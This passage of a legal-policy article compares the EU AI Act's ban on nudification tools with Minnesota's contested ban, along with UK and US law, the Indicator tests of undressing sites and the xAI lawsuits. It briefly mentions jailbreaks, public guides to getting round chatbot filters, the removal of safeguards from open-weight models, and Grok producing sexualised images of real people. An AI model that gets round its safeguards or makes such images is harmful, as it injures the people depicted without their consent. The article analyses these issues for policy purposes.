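The legal text joins the two conditions with "and", so a generator that couldn't produce a convincing nude would not need a filter for nudes. Radel-Cormann's summary instead presents missing safeguards as a separate ground.

The recitals list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. No single measure is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

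The text sets no maximum failure rate, and its wording can be read strictly or leniently. The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which is stricter than reducing its likelihood. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a persistent user may well get a forbidden picture. A regulator could call that result reproducible, and the company could answer that no competitor does better. Regulators and courts will have to decide which reading applies, but "demonstrably" at least implies that a company needs test results to show them.

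The ban on use is narrower than the ban on release. It covers only deployers who use a system to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Making a fake nude from a colleague's photograph at home for personal use is therefore a matter for criminal law. A separate EU directive requires every member state, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create and publish sexually explicit fakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

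The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. An undressing site with a yearly turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, so an order to take the system off the market may matter more than the fine.

### An undressing site, a chatbot and a set of weights

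An undressing site that advertises itself as one looks like the easiest case, because under the AI Act a system's intended purpose depends partly on how its provider advertises it. Minnesota legislators heard of tools that promise to "Undress Any Girl You Want". A more careful operator could claim that the site is only for people who consent. Under the Act's recitals, such a site should have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent, which a tick-box for the user does not provide.

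In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked the ten most-visited undressing sites for the news outlet Indicator on the day the ban took effect. Nine were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. Their main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings.

Indicator tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using a picture of nobody identifiable was the ethical way to test, but it can't prove a breach of point (ba), because a site could in principle accept this picture and reject one of a real person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or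 legal protection for tests with donated photographs.

Nine sites were reachable on the first morning of the ban, which shows that it needs active enforcement, though not that it has failed. Many of the operators may be hard to find, but the companies they depend on are easier to reach. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them.

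A general chatbot with layered checks is in a much better position. Its purpose is lawful, and one picture that slips through doesn't make its safeguards inadequate. Their adequacy depends on whether the company anticipated the misuse and fixes holes that people report. A public guide to getting around a filter makes that misuse foreseeable, so a company that leaves the hole open for months would struggle to defend itself. A regulator could use the guides Clubic described in June as evidence if the same methods still work.

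An open-weight generator is the hardest of the three to judge. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to banned practices. But Article 5 applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model is only one component of a system, so a publisher who releases only the weights can argue that it hasn't released a system. If the release does count, the outcome depends on what qualifies as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a separate image checker takes a line or two of code and is probably not significant, while retraining the model on thousands of nude pictures probably is. Downloading an add-on that somebody else has already trained, which takes a minute and no skill, falls between the two.

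A publisher that filters its training data carefully could still be exposed to liability if such add-ons don't count as significant. If they do count, a publisher could rely on safeguards that any user can undo in an afternoon. The recitals lessen this problem by making open-source release a factor in deciding which repairs are reasonable.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) raised this problem in April in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation that supported the ban. They argued that no developer can rule out jailbreaks, or tricks that get around a system's restrictions, and that the law should exempt systems that take considerable effort to bypass. They also wanted liability to move to anyone who removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application on it. The final text largely adopts their proposal on effort. It has no explicit rule on removing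 safeguards, though an operator who turns an open model into an undressing site is the provider of that site.

Indicator found at least two sites sending photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The site operators are clearly responsible. Whether Alibaba is also responsible depends on which model the sites used, how much they changed it, and what safeguards it had at release.

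### Minnesota's stricter ban

Minnesota's law began with the case of three women who told legislators that a friend they trusted had used AI to make nude images of them. One of the women had known him for over 20 years. He had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account, and he had made such images of more than 80 other women.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* is aimed at the tools. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let a user "nudify" a picture, which means realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show. The law differs from Europe's in ways that matter to every image company:

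| | EU, points (ba) and 1a | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| If the person consents | Allowed | No exception |
| If the company has good safeguards | General-purpose systems allowed | No exception |
| Body parts covered | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast |
| Main exception for tools | Outcome requires significant technical modification | Tool requires the user's own technical or artistic skill |
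| Maximum penalty | A share of turnover or a fixed sum | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Can victims sue under it? | Left to national law | Yes, for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages |

The list of body parts comes from Minnesota's criminal code. Read literally, it covers the bikini pictures that Europe's list leaves out. It also covers an app that shows a man how he would look in swimming shorts, even if he uploaded the photograph himself, because the list includes thighs and the law makes no exception for consent. The same reading would prevent a patient from using such an app to see her surgical scars.

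Minnesota's AI nudification ban passed by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that on September 4 Judge Donovan Frank let the state keep enforcing the law, writing that the constitutional issues "are complex" and would get a full examination later. He found that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm.

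On October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No court has decided whether the law is constitutional, and no later ruling had been reported by early December.

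### Is an undressing tool speech?

xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content. American courts test such laws with strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. xAI accepts that protecting people from fake nudes is a legitimate aim. Its objection is that the law sweeps in far more.

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) agrees, although he thinks people should shun both Grok and undressing apps. He compares the law with an older Minnesota statute against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020. That statute applies only when somebody shares a picture intentionally and without consent, and it has seven exemptions, including for medicine, journalism and research. The new law applies regardless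 of intent or consent, and exempts only tools that require skill to use.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that xAI supplies a tool and that any speech belongs to the users. The office argues that xAI can't speak for those users, because it forbids them to make these pictures and sues some of them for it. The office also argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, whatever message a picture carries. If the court agrees, it should apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needn't choose the least restrictive means. The office also points out that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it against the company. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its valid ones, such as stopping child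 abuse images.

The state's lawyers cite a ruling that compared selling code-breaking tools to selling lock picks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a court can describe a lock pick without mentioning what it will open, but it can't identify an editing tool that Minnesota forbids without looking at the pictures the tool produces. The argument about xAI's own position is stronger, since the company claims to block the same pictures it says users have a right to make. Even so, the law's lack of an exception for consent is hard to defend under either test. Europe's prohibition has one and still covers the women who testified, and Minnesota could add one without weakening their protection. The court could also read the law more narrowly, as the state's lawyers point out.

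A court blocked much of California's law on deceptive election material, but a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a better case. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and few people would consider a fake nude of a classmate political speech.

### Makers, users and platforms

British law and American federal law divide responsibility differently again:

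| Law | Makers of tools | Users | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Must not release purpose-built tools or general ones without adequate safeguards | Banned only in professional use | No separate duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | No direct duty | No direct duty | Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services |
| UK law | Offence for generators designed to make child abuse images; ban on tools for undressing adults announced in January 2026 | Offence to create, or ask for, an intimate image of an adult without consent | Must assess risks, limit exposure to illegal images and remove them swiftly |
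| US Take It Down Act | No duty | Offence to publish, or threaten to publish | Must remove reported images within 48 hours |

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, treats a realistic AI fake much like a real intimate photograph. For adults, the crime is knowingly publishing the picture without consent, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it doesn't break this law. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to run a removal system and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The Act helps only after a picture has appeared and the victim has found it, and it doesn't settle who counts as the publisher of a picture that Grok's own account posted at a stranger's request.

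Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so a prompt can be enough. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence for makers of tools that generate child abuse images. To address undressing tools, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised in January to make it illegal for companies to supply tools "designed" to create non-consensual intimate images. That wording would cover the sites Indicator tested, but probably not a general product such as Grok.

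Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can act against X as a platform. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on January 12 and remains open. Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. On October 14 Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child abuse images. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site or internet providers to block it. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

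The European Commission is also investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that this law should already have helped prevent the episode, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. She has a good case about what happened in public on X. But the Digital Services Act mainly governs how pictures spread on platforms, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann point out, so Europe needed the new prohibition to cover fakes made in private apps, which may never reach a platform.

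American courts will have to decide how much responsibility lies with the maker. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Several other plaintiffs blame the company, alleging that Grok produced naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, over sexualised images (Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). These cases are separate from the claim that xAI trained Grok on abuse images.

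Both the user and the company can be at fault, since a user can break the law with a tool that the company should have secured. Suing the user does little for victims who don't know who made the pictures. More than half of victims don't know, according to material that RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, gave Minnesota's legislators.
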